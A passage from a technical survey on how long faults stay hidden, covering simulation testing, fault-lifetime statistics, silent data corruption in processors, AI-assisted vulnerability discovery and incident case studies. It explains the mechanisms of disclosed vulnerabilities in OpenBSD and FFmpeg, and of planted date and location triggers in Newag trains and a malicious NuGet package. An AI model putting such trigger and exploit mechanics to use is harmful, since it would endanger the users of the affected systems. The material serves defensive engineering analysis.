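The methods above can make rare events more likely, but they don't age the system. Deterministic simulation testing does this by running the system on a simulated clock. *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (TigerBeetle, 2026) explains how the makers of TigerBeetle use this method on their database, which records financial transactions and keeps copies of its data on several machines, called replicas. The simulator runs the real code for storing data and for reaching agreement between replicas, but it replaces the real network and disks with simulated ones, so it can delay a message or return damaged data at any time.

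Deterministic simulation is more useful than an ordinary stress test for two reasons. First, a single number, called a seed, determines all the random choices, so the same seed and the same version of the code reproduce a run exactly. Second, the simulator can skip idle time. If nothing is due to happen for five seconds, it can immediately move the clock forward by five seconds. According to *Deterministic Simulation Testing*, a page in the TigerBeetle database's documentation, one minute of simulation is equivalent to days of real-world testing.

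If a minute covers two days, the simulator can reach day 50 in 25 minutes and the end of the tenth year in about 30 hours. It could then expose many timer faults, including planted ones with triggers far longer than any real-time test, but only if a single simulated run lasts that long without a restart. *November in TigerLand* (2024) reports that TigerBeetle's makers have given the simulator 1,000 processor cores. However, 1,000 separate runs of two simulated days each would never reach day 50, for the same reason that testing extra copies of a system does not rule out a timer fault.

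Exact replay also helps with diagnosis. *Exploring the Role of Diagnosis in Software Failure* (Hatton, 2001) uses the term "diagnostic distance" for the number of changes in a system's state between when a fault acts and when somebody sees the failure. Hatton and a colleague once spent about three months, on and off, tracing a failure to one line in a program of more than 70,000 lines. With a seed, an engineer can repeat the run and stop it at any point before the failure to see when the state first went wrong.

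TigerBeetle's replicas should all end up with the same bytes in the same places on disk, so a tester can also compare them to find an error that hasn't yet affected any output. This comparison would not reveal an error that occurs in the same way on every replica.

*TigerBeetle 0.16.11* (2025) reports an evaluation by Jepsen, an outside firm that specialises in testing distributed databases. Jepsen found seven crashes, slow responses when one machine failed, and requests that the system retried forever. It found only two faults that produced wrong results: some queries with several conditions returned incomplete answers, and a debugging tool gave incorrect times. The developers later fixed everything except the endless retries.

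The incomplete answers surprised the developers. They write in *Fuzzer Blind Spots (Meet Jepsen!)* (2025) that they had expected Jepsen to find bugs mainly in the less tested parts of the system, and four fuzzers already covered the part that handles queries. Heavy testing by one team can miss a fault that another team's tests find, even when the fault does not take long to appear.

The evaluation's results for the database's core are encouraging, but this is one study of one product, and Jepsen did not set out to measure how well the simulator finds timer faults. The database is also a favourable case because its developers designed it for simulation. For instance, they avoid running several threads in the parts that control the database, since the threads would execute in a different order from run to run.

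A simulator cannot test the things it replaces. In 2024, TigerBeetle's developers added a separate test of the full system, including the libraries that other programs use to connect to the database. That same month, they fixed several subtle bugs in the code that handles real networks and storage. Hardware and firmware (the software built into a device) are even harder to cover. A simulated disk behaves the way its programmers think a disk behaves, so it will not reproduce an overflowing counter inside a real one. Similarly, a simulator built from the manual for the Windows clock function would not include the undocumented second drop described earlier.

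This is a serious limitation for a composed system. A supplier's module may arrive without source code, start its own threads and read the real clock. A team that can't run it in the simulator has to write a simplified model of it. The simulation can then run the team's own code through ten simulated years, but the supplier's module has run only for as long as somebody has tested it in real time.

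## Field data: how long faults stay hidden in working systems

Products in service run on far more machines and for much longer than they do in any test. Records of their failures and repairs show which faults testing missed, and sometimes how long those faults had been there.

### Rare faults and many customers

The best-known records come from IBM. In 1984, Edward Adams published an analysis of the design faults that customers had reported in the company's software between 1975 and 1980. He assumed that each fault causes failures at random, at its own average rate. Ladkin writes in *Taking Software Seriously* (2005) that a third of the reports concerned faults that would cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months (5,000 years) of operation. Littlewood and Strigini used the same data in 1993.

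The faults came to light because IBM had many customers, not because any one of them ran a machine for 5,000 years. If a product contains 300 faults of this kind and runs on 1,000 machines, each machine will fail because of one of them about once in 17 years, so most customers will think the product very reliable. The maker, however, will hear of about 60 such failures a year. A year-long test on ten machines would usually reveal at most one of the 300 faults.

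Littlewood and Strigini use this spread of rates to explain why debugging slows down. In one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. The system had run nearly 12 times as long by the 130th failure as by the 40th, but the estimate had grown less than fourfold.

Even careful developers ship some faults. Ladkin and three other specialists agreed in 2004 that good practice left less than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code. The best result Ladkin knew of was 0.04 per thousand, on a smart card project. A program of a million lines would therefore contain fewer than 1,000 defects under good practice, and about 40 at the smart card project's rate.

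Ladkin concludes from Adams's data that statistical testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of failures. This seems too pessimistic, because rarely triggered faults each cause few failures. Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive repair came from removing a small number of frequent faults early in a product's life. After that, he thought a typical user should usually wait for a fault to cause trouble before installing the fix, because fixes can introduce new faults. This advice makes sense for faults that affect one customer at a time, but not for a date fault that will affect every customer on the same day.

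Having many customers also helps less in finding a fault that depends on running time, because the first failure will occur on whichever machine has run longest without a restart, perhaps one whose owner rarely installs updates.

### Fault lifetimes in the Linux kernel

Adams's data show how often faults act, but not how long they existed before anyone removed them. Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, measured this for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and all Android phones. When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes" tag that names the change that introduced it. Qu collected the tags from April 2005 to January 2026, which gave 125,183 pairs of a faulty change and its fix, and calculated the time between the two for the 123,696 pairs with usable dates.

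The average bug lasted 2.1 years, but half lasted less than about 0.7 years. About 13.5% lasted more than five years, and 4.2% lasted more than ten. The longest-lived bug, in code for network card settings, lasted 20.7 years.

| Kind of bug | Number | Average life (years) | Median life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race condition (depends on the order of events) | 1,188 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| Integer overflow | 298 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
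| Memory leak | 2,846 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Reference-count error | 2,209 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| Use of an empty pointer | 4,931 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Memory leaks and reference-count errors can build up for months before they cause a failure, whereas using a null pointer usually causes a crash at once. In Qu's data, the bugs that build up lasted longer, as expected. But Qu sorted the bugs by keywords in the developers' descriptions, and many fitted no category, so the comparison is rough.

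Bugs also lasted longer in parts of the kernel that people test less. They lasted an average of 4.2 years in drivers for CAN, a network used inside vehicles, compared with 1.1 years in BPF, which lets users run small programs inside the kernel. Qu thinks developers probably find BPF bugs sooner because they fuzz BPF heavily.

A fault that stays hidden for years can still appear in a short test run. In August 2006, a developer fixed a deadlock in the kernel's network filter and introduced a reference-count error. The kernel counts how many parts of the system are using an object and frees its memory when the count reaches zero. After the change, the count could go up twice but down only once, in which case the memory was never freed and a later clean-up step could wait forever. Another developer fixed the error in August 2025 and could reproduce it by running one of the kernel's own tests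 in a loop for about 20 minutes. According to Qu, nobody had run that sequence in 19 years.

### Faults missing from the records

Studies like these include only faults that somebody found. Suppose a program starts with 100 faults, of which 50 are found after one year and 50 after 30 years. A researcher who studies its records after 20 years will see 50 faults with an average life of one year, although the true average for all 100 is 15.5 years. Statisticians call this right-censoring, and it affects new code most. By 2026, no bug introduced in 2022 could have a recorded life of ten years.

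Qu's records also have a fixed starting point. The longest recorded lifetime, 20.7 years, is as long as the records, so that bug may be older. A bug fixed in 2015 could have a recorded lifetime of ten years at most. When Qu looked only at fixes made in 2025, the average lifetime was 2.8 years instead of 2.1, and 19.4% of the bugs had lasted more than five years.

Missing tags also make the average too high. Only about 28% of the changes that mention a fix carry the tag, and developers seem to have used it rarely in the early years. None of the 1,033 tagged bugs from 2010 was fixed within a year, which is hard to believe unless the quick fixes from that period are missing from the data. The 2.1-year average is therefore a rough figure for well-documented bugs, and it excludes bugs that are still hidden.

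The IBM data have the same limitation. If 1,000 machines run for five years, a fault that causes a failure once in 50,000 years of operation has about a 10% chance of appearing on at least one of them. For every such fault in the customers' reports, about nine more would remain undetected in the software.

### Processors that give wrong answers

Field records have also changed what engineers believe about hardware. They used to expect a defective processor to crash or report an error. For a long time, they blamed silent data corruption (wrong results with no error signal) mainly on cosmic rays and similar disturbances, and assumed a rate of about one fault per million devices.

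In 2021, Google and Meta reported a much more common cause. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) described Google processors with small manufacturing defects that occasionally gave wrong answers but otherwise seemed healthy. Google found a few such cores per several thousand machines. Meta found hundreds of faulty processors in hundreds of thousands of machines. One of these processors calculated 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156.24, which led to missing rows in a database.

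In *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild*, Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022) reported silent data corruption in about one device in a thousand at Meta. They explained that a processor may multiply 3 by 5 correctly but get 3 times 4 wrong, because the defect affects only certain patterns of bits. The same calculation may also succeed at one voltage, clock speed or temperature and fail at another. Errors can also appear as a device ages. The team repeated one sequence of calculations on a device every day, and it gave correct results for six months before it failed.

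Alibaba's cloud business provided the first detailed statistics. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, ran 633 tests from the manufacturer on more than a million processors over 32 months and found silent data corruption in 3.61 of every 10,000. The rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.29 per 10,000 across processor designs, and newer designs did not have lower rates.

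The faults affected five kinds of operation, including floating-point arithmetic and data exchange between cores. Wang and colleagues studied 27 faulty processors closely. In 19, the defect caused wrong calculations. In the other eight, it left different cores with inconsistent data, which only a multithreaded test can detect. Errors in floating-point numbers mostly changed the less significant digits, so a check for implausible values would probably miss them.

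*Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) uses figures from Google to estimate that about 5,000 chips per million pass factory tests despite a manufacturing defect or the beginnings of an early failure. The industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption, with a range of 318 to 1,857 across eleven computing platforms. Mitra and colleagues consider these minimum figures because their own tests are incomplete.

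### Acceptance tests and tests in service

According to Mitra and colleagues, chip makers often regard more than a few minutes of testing per chip as impractical. Dixit and colleagues describe later tests, run on complete racks, that last from a few hours to a week. Operators used to stop testing at that point and rely on the hardware to report any later problem, but hardware does not report silent faults.

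Mitra and colleagues counted how many defective machines Google found by each method on one widely used platform. Each row in the table leaves out machines that the methods above it had already found.

| How Google found the defect | Share of defective machines | Machines per million |
|---|---|---|
| A few days of tests after installation, before any real work | 12% | 479 |
| Tests during the machine's service life | 29% | 1,099 |
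| Monitoring of crashes and other suspicious events | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks inside users' software | 10% | 393 |

The acceptance tests missed 88% of the defective machines that Google eventually found, partly because a defective chip can go a long time without an error. Among processors already known to cause silent corruption, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or one every 51 days. If errors came at random at that rate, a three-day test would have about a 6% chance of detecting one.

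Another reason is that some defects develop later. Of the chips that Google returned to their makers for analysis, 29% failed tests they had previously passed, and the makers could not reproduce any fault in another 36%. The 29% is good evidence that chips change in service, but the share may not hold for the whole fleet, because Google returns fewer than 10% of its defective chips and chooses the interesting ones.

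Alibaba, by contrast, found 90% of its faulty processors in tests before service and only 10% in regular tests during service. The results differ partly because of what each company counts. Google's figures include machines that crash and exclude any that failed tests before installation. Alibaba counted only silent corruption and relied mainly on one set of tests, so its total leaves out processors whose faults those tests could not detect. Some of its faulty processors had passed several rounds of regular tests before failing one, and silent corruption still reached its customers' services.

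Acceptance tests therefore seem to miss at least a tenth of the defective processors, and perhaps most of them. Operators have responded by testing throughout a machine's life. Meta (2025) tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance and runs much shorter tests alongside normal work. It also looks for patterns in application errors and says this works 41% better than its test-based methods.

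### Errors in AI training clusters

Companies train large AI models on thousands of processors working together for weeks, so a wrong number from one processor can spread to all the others. Lockwood's *Silent data corruption* reports that Google saw such events every week or two during training, and that Meta saw six in 54 days on 16,000 graphics processors. Meta's rate works out to one event every 394 years for each processor, but one every nine days for the whole cluster. As with the IBM product and its 1,000 customers, a fault that is rare in each unit appears often across all of them.

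Mitra and colleagues added checks to thousands of training jobs, covering 1% of their running time. AI processors known to be defective gave a wrong output about once every 45 days of checking, a rate similar to that of ordinary processors.

Some of these errors are easy to notice. If a calculation produces a value that is not a number, that value spreads through later calculations and can stop the whole cluster. Meta describes a less visible case, in which an error slightly changes the gradients, the numbers that determine how training adjusts the model. The other processors accept the wrong values, and training appears to continue normally. Engineers may not notice the effects for weeks or months. By then, restarting from a saved copy of the model may not help, because errors may have already built up in that copy.

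Researchers have begun to measure this damage by introducing errors on purpose. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) did so while training language models on a single graphics processor, and found that a small local fault could seriously disturb training. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a defence that repeats part of each calculation and checks for abnormal growth in the results. If the defence finds a problem, it reruns the step before changing the model.

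The defence caught 71% of the introduced errors in one small model and 63% in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It caught 43% and 41% of errors that changed only ten numbers, compared with 86% and 78% of those that changed 100,000. Real errors may also differ from the ones researchers introduce. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated defects in the circuits of a graphics processor and found that most of the resulting bit errors changed several bits at once, so experiments that flip single bits imitate such defects poorly.

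### Old faults that AI models found

Reading the code can reveal some software faults before they cause a failure. In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic published the results of a search by Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that it had not released to the public. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers gave the model a program's source code and asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a fault might be, and ran the program to check. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file.

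The oldest fault they describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Computers on a network number the bytes they send with a 32-bit count that returns to zero after reaching its limit. OpenBSD compared two of these numbers by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign, which works if they are less than 2³¹ apart. Genuine numbers are always that close, but the code did not check one of the numbers it received. An attacker could crash the system by sending a number about 2³¹ away, which the code treated as both too low and too high. The repair suggested for module B in the timer example also uses subtraction, and it also depends on an assumption about the numbers the module receives.

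The other main example is in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use. Its decoder divides each frame of video into slices and numbers them with a 32-bit counter, but stores the numbers in a table with only 16 bits per entry. An entry of 65,535 means "no slice here". Ordinary video has a few slices per frame, so this causes no trouble. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them has the number 65,535, and the decoder can't distinguish it from an empty entry and writes outside its memory.

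The mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code. Anthropic therefore gives the vulnerability's age as 16 years. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the problem.

Finding these faults was fairly cheap. The OpenBSD search cost less than $20,000 for about 1,000 runs, which also produced several dozen other findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. But these are examples Anthropic chose to publish. Carlini and colleagues write that many of the model's findings were ten or twenty years old, but they don't give a full distribution of ages. They also concentrated on memory errors, partly because an existing tool can confirm them reliably. That tool would not detect a counter that gives the wrong time after 50 days.

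The larger totals are harder to interpret. In a May update on *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from outside firms, had checked 1,752 that the model rated as serious, and confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as serious. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examined Anthropic's public list of findings about five months after the project began. The list showed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, which made Garrity doubt the high confirmation rate. Of the faults that both the model and the software's maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%.

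Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examined how much of this was due to a better model. It found that the model was clearly better at exploiting vulnerabilities, but did not establish how much better it was at finding them. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 level. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same faults with that much money. Anthropic's best evidence that the model was better at finding vulnerabilities is that Mozilla found 271 in one version of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

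Epoch AI thought the new model's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which faults mattered. Both save human time, which now limits how quickly maintainers can fix the faults models find. Whichever model deserves the credit, reading the code exposed faults that decades of use and millions of automated tests had missed.

Nobody knows how many faults the searches missed. Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, after several other AI tools had already searched the code. Curl may have few vulnerabilities left, or the tools may all overlook the same ones, just as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment often failed on the same inputs.

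## Case reports: systems that failed late

Incident reports explain how a single fault escaped testing, which field records rarely do even though they cover thousands of faults. Good reports identify the module and the condition that triggered the failure, and describe what the tests did instead of producing that condition.

### Faults set by running time

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran was running but never engaged the missile. Auditors working for the US Congress later read the battery's software and explained the failure in GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

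After a Patriot radar detects a missile, the battery's computer predicts where the missile will appear next. The radar ignores everything outside a small region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time. The system's clock counted the time since start-up in whole tenths of a second, and the computer had to convert this count into a number with a fractional part. Its registers held only 24 bits, and one tenth has no exact binary form, so the converted time was slightly too small. The audit figures imply a loss of about 95 billionths of a second per tick, or roughly one part in a million.

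| Hours of continuous running | Time error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Officials told the auditors that a Patriot cannot track a Scud once the gate has shifted by 50%, which happens after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times that far.

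The Patriot's designers had no reason to expect such long runs. They built it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, and to move every few hours so that the enemy would not find it. The gate's shift is proportional to both the running time and the target's speed. Scaled down from the figures in the table, the shift after four hours of running against a Mach 2 aircraft would have been only about 11 metres. The code was good enough for that job, but became dangerous when the Army kept the batteries in fixed positions and used them against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5.

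The Army changed the Patriot's software six times during the conflict, but it lacked data from long runs. Patriots had no built-in recorder, and American commanders decided against portable ones because they feared these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing a 20% shift in the radar's range gate after eight hours of continuous operation.

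The office corrected the calculation and released new software on 16 February. Five days later, it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, but did not define "very long". Officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. GAO notes that they never used the Israeli data to work out the limit. Simple proportion would have given it, since a 20% shift in eight hours implies a 50% shift, enough to lose a target, in 20 hours. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the failure. Until then, restarting the system every few hours would have kept the gate in place, and each restart took no more than 90 seconds.

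The auditors checked the Army's explanation against the machine instructions, so the mechanism is almost certain. Correct software might not have saved the barracks, because an interceptor can still miss.

The Boeing 787 had a timer fault that harmed nobody. In a rule published in the Federal Register on 1 May 2015, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned that a 787 could lose all its alternating-current power after 248 days of continuous power. A software counter in each generator control unit overflows after 248 days, which sends the unit into a failsafe mode. The FAA does not give the counter's size, but it is probably a signed 32-bit counter that advances every hundredth of a second, since that would overflow after 2³¹ hundredths of a second, or 248.55 days.

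The aircraft has four main units, one for each engine-mounted generator, and each has its own counter. This redundancy gives no protection if an airline powers up all four units at the same time, because their counters then overflow at the same time, whatever the aircraft is doing. Powering them up on different days would have kept the failures apart, but nobody had a reason to do that without knowing about the fault.

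Boeing found the overflow in laboratory testing, so testing can find a fault like this. The FAA cites no case of it in flight and does not explain whether the laboratory ran a unit for 248 days or brought the counter near its limit more quickly. The discovery still came late, because Boeing had already delivered 258 of the aircraft (Catchpole, *FAA says software problem with Boeing 787s could be catastrophic*).

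The FAA told airlines to switch off each aircraft's power at least once every 120 days, at an estimated cost of $85 a time. An airline that missed one shutdown would still reach the next at 240 days, eight days before the overflow. Replacing the software took much longer. Boeing first issued instructions for it in December 2015, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) required it by November 2019. To correct the one counter, airlines also had to update a set of interface software and, on some aircraft, install new fuel-measuring software.

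A more recent case concerns NVIDIA's B200, a processor used for AI. Google Cloud's *Known issues* page describes two B200 firmware faults that can interrupt work. One warning sign is that a machine has been running for more than 65 days. Google advises customers to reset the processors at least once every 60 days.

NVIDIA explains the 60-day fault in its notes on a related system, the B300. The firmware that manages NVLink, the connection between processors, has a counter that tracks the total time spent processing NVLink messages. After about 60 days of uptime, a defect involving this counter can make the driver hang. The exact day may depend on how busy the processor has been, which could be why both companies give approximate figures. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* describes the release that repairs the fault on the B200.

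Neither company describes the tests that missed the fault. The field studies found that large operators run acceptance tests on new machines for a week at most, so those tests would have ended long before the fault appeared. An operator who starts thousands of these processors on the same day, as for a long training job, could see many of them hang at about the same time.

### Dormant code woken by a change elsewhere

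On 19 July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed over 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). The machines had been running the faulty code for months. CrowdStrike's product, the sensor, monitors a computer for signs of attack. New versions of the sensor contain code, while smaller, more frequent updates contain only detection rules, which a part of the sensor called the Content Interpreter reads and applies.

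CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) gives enough detail to follow the fault from its origin to the crash:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor that could detect attacks on the channels Windows programs use to communicate. A definitions file listed 21 input fields for the new rules. The code that gathered the inputs supplied only 20.
2. Developers ran 12 automated test cases before the release. Every rule in them had a wildcard in field 21, meaning that any value would match. The interpreter had no need to look at the missing input, and the tests passed.
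3. A stress test on a range of operating systems and workloads used a rule that matched any possible value, so it passed too.
4. On 5 March, CrowdStrike sent customers the first real rules, and more followed in April. These also had a wildcard in field 21.
5. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required something specific in field 21. A checking tool, the Content Validator, compared them with the definitions file, which promised 21 inputs, and accepted them.
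6. The next time Windows notified a sensor of communication between programs, the interpreter tried to read the 21st of 20 values. It read past the end of the list into memory that did not belong to it. The sensor runs inside the Windows kernel, so the whole machine crashed.

Converge Digest's *Crowdstrike posts Root Cause Analysis on July 19th Incident* (2024) gives the dates in step 4. The fault stayed hidden for 136 days, from the first rules to the crash, and running the machines longer would not have revealed it sooner. Machines that had run for a month were as safe on 18 July, and as exposed the next day, as machines that had just started.

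The trigger was also simple. One test with an ordinary pattern in field 21 would have crashed the sensor in the laboratory. CrowdStrike tested each sensor release with fuzzing, stress tests with deliberately introduced faults, and long-running tests. Microsoft's certification tests came afterward and used the rules current at the time, but no rule before 19 July required anything specific in field 21. The failure fits Kuhn and colleagues' finding that most failures need only a few conditions, but the testers missed it because they never varied the pattern in field 21.

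One file specified 21 inputs, but another piece of code supplied only 20. Comparing the two numbers would have revealed the fault without running any code. CrowdStrike has since added that comparison to the tool that builds the sensor, and added a check in the interpreter that stops it from reading past the end of a list. It also began testing each field with something other than a wildcard.

Google Cloud had a similar failure on 12 June 2025. Google's incident report, reproduced in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), concerns Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May, engineers added a new kind of quota check. They released it one region at a time, a standard precaution, but the new code ran only if a policy used the new feature. No policy did, so the release reached every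 region without the faulty code ever running.

Two weeks later, somebody entered a policy and mistakenly left some fields blank. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds. Service Control had no code to handle the blank fields, so it crashed in every region when it tried to use them, and crashed again each time it restarted.

Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the new check everywhere within 40. In some of the larger regions, a second latent fault slowed the recovery. Many copies of Service Control restarted together and did not wait random intervals before retrying, so they overloaded the database they all read from. One of these regions took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Restarting one copy in a test would not have revealed the overload, and a whole-system test would have revealed it only if the testers had crashed a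 large region on purpose.

Google may be too confident in writing that a feature flag, which turns on new code for a few projects at a time, would have exposed the fault before it reached customers. With a flag, the new check would have run earlier, but it failed on blank fields, so one of the early projects would also have needed a policy with blank fields.

The third company, Cloudflare (2025), carries traffic for many websites. Its Bot Management module uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or an automated program. The model reads a file listing the traits, or features, it should consider. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes from a database query and sends it to its whole network. To save time, the module reserves memory in advance for up to 200 features. It was using about 60, so the limit seemed high enough.

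At 11:05 UTC on 18 November 2025, Cloudflare engineers began changing database permissions so that users could see the details of some tables they could already reach indirectly. The query behind the feature file looked up columns by table name without specifying a database, so it began returning a second set of columns from underlying tables with the same name. The file grew past 200 features, more than the newer version of Cloudflare's traffic-handling software could accept, and the software stopped. Visitors to customers' sites began seeing errors at 11:28.

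Each part of Cloudflare's system behaved as its developers intended. The permissions change improved security, the database answered the query correctly, and the limit protected the machine's memory. The fault was an assumption that the query would always return columns from one database, which nobody checked when the permissions changed. This case resembles that of the soup company's confirmation emails, except that Cloudflare noticed the problem within minutes.

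The failure was much harder to explain than to notice. The new permissions had reached only part of the database, so the query, which ran every five minutes, could produce a good file or a bad one, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's public status page, which another company hosts, coincidentally went down at the same time, and some engineers suspected an attack. The team did not settle on the feature file as the cause until 13:37, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30.

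Customers on an older version of the same software saw no errors. Instead, the oversized file made the module give every request a score of zero, so any site that blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real visitors. A monitor that counts error pages would not have detected the problem for these customers.

Cloudflare does not explain how the file passed the limit of 200 features when doubling 60 features gives only 120. It also gives no date for the query or the limit, so the fault may have been there for years before the permissions change. The 23 minutes between that change and the first errors measure only how quickly the trigger acted.

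All three companies released code more cautiously than data. CrowdStrike put new sensors through extensive internal testing and then Microsoft's certification, but sent rules to every customer at once. Google released code region by region, but released policies everywhere in seconds. Cloudflare sent its feature file across the network every few minutes because bots change their behaviour quickly. But a new kind of data can have the same effect as new code, because it can make the module that reads it run instructions for the first time. CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages, and Google has promised to do the same for data that it copies worldwide.

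A failure in London in October 2026 involved both physical equipment and software. Google Cloud (2026) describes a data centre with two mains supplies, A and B, and a bank of diesel generators. If the mains fail, an industrial controller starts the generators while batteries carry the load for about five minutes. A second controller stands by in case the first breaks down.

On 14 October, a routine quarterly test of the generators revealed a problem that required repairs on supply B. Engineers opened B's circuit breaker for the repairs, and the site ran on A alone. On 20 October, an underground cable fault outside the site cut off A. The controller should have started the generators. But its sensors measured the voltage on the utility company's side of the breakers, where B was still live, and its program did not check whether B's breaker was closed. It therefore treated B as available, even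 though B's power could not reach the building. The standby controller used the same program and sensors, so it failed in the same way.

On-site staff tried to transfer the load remotely, but the controller blocked them because of the same voltage reading. The batteries ran out about seven minutes after the cable failed. The outage lasted just over six hours and spread beyond the building because the work that moved to neighbouring data centres overloaded some of them.

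This fault appeared only when a breaker was open on one supply and the other supply failed. Google does not say what the quarterly tests covered, but a test with one breaker open and the other supply cut would have exposed it. Since the outage, engineers have changed the controller to check the breakers as well as the voltage, and have tested the generators by cutting off the supply in use. Testing can itself lead to changes in a system. Here, a test correctly found a problem, and the repairs that followed set up the failure by leaving the site in an unusual arrangement for six days.

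Google had reported a smaller case earlier in the year. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter shared by all its Gemini AI models sent some requests down a code path that overloaded the filter. For almost two hours, customers got errors from every Gemini model on the affected service.

### Planted delays

The best-documented dispute about a planted delay concerns the Impuls, an electric train made by the Polish manufacturer Newag and used by several regional railways in Poland. In 2022, some of these trains did not start after an independent workshop, SPS, had serviced them. SPS hired three security researchers from the group Dragon Sector, who extracted the software from the trains' computers.

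In December 2023, the researchers reported that they had found deliberate locks. One version of the software would stop a train from running after it had spent at least ten days at the map coordinates of workshops belonging to Newag's competitors. Another train's computer would report a faulty compressor if the day of the month was 21 or later, the month was November or later, and the year was 2021 or later. Because the program compared the three numbers separately, the condition was true only on or after the 21st of November and December, and the train would have recovered each January.

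A railway's acceptance tests would be unlikely to trigger either lock, because they take place on a working line shortly after delivery, and the locks depended on where the train went for repairs and on a later date. The faults were discovered because trains stopped, and a workshop with a commercial reason to find out why paid someone to read the code.

Newag denies deliberately putting anything in its software to cause failures and has suggested that somebody else tampered with the trains. It sued SPS and the three researchers, alleging copyright infringement and unfair competition, and the case was still before a Warsaw court at the end of 2024. The researchers were working for a competitor of Newag's repair business, so there is good reason to want an independent examination. However, they reported finding locks in trains belonging to several operators, which would be hard to explain as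 tampering by one workshop. Even if a court accepts that the code was there, establishing who wrote it and why will depend on evidence from outside the software.

In November 2025, the security company Socket reported nine harmful packages on NuGet, a public collection of libraries for Microsoft's .NET platform. One of them, MCDbRepository, correctly helps a program work with a database. But from 8 August 2027, each query would have had a one in five chance of shutting down the program that made it. Socket found the date by analysing the code, 21 months before the shutdowns would have begun.

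A program that crashes on only some queries seems to have an ordinary intermittent bug, and by 2027 few developers would suspect a library they had installed years earlier. But anyone who set the clock past the trigger date and made 20 queries would have had a 99% chance of seeing a crash. They wouldn't have needed to know the exact date, because this trigger stays on once its date has passed. A team that set its clock to January 2038 to check for the overflow of Unix time would have found the fault by accident. The same test would have missed the lock in the Polish train, because that lock was inactive in January.

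### What case reports cannot show

These cases show in detail how delayed faults get past serious testing, but not how often. Estimating a rate would require knowing how many counters never overflow in service and how many permission or policy changes do no harm, and nobody writes incident reports about those. Cloudflare called its failure its worst since 2019, so that failure is a poor guide to what usually happens when the company changes a database.

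The selection also distorts the kinds of fault that appear. Public investigations follow crashes on millions of computers but not wrong numbers that nobody notices. The customers whose bot scores all fell to zero are in the record only because a more visible failure had the same cause. Faults that testers catch before release are rarely reported either, so collected cases make testing look less effective than it is. The Boeing 787 is an exception because the aircraft were already flying and the law required a public notice. Long delays are probably under-represented too, as they are in the Linux records.

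The known cases of planted faults are those in which somebody became suspicious enough to read the code, so they provide little evidence of how skilled uncaught saboteurs are.

Most of the reports also come from the company responsible. They are often the best source available, because the company's engineers have the logs and the code, which outsiders usually lack. But a company writing to its customers after a failure has reasons to present the cause as unusual and the remedy as complete. The Patriot report is stronger evidence in this respect, because the auditors worked for neither the Army nor the manufacturer and checked the calculations themselves.

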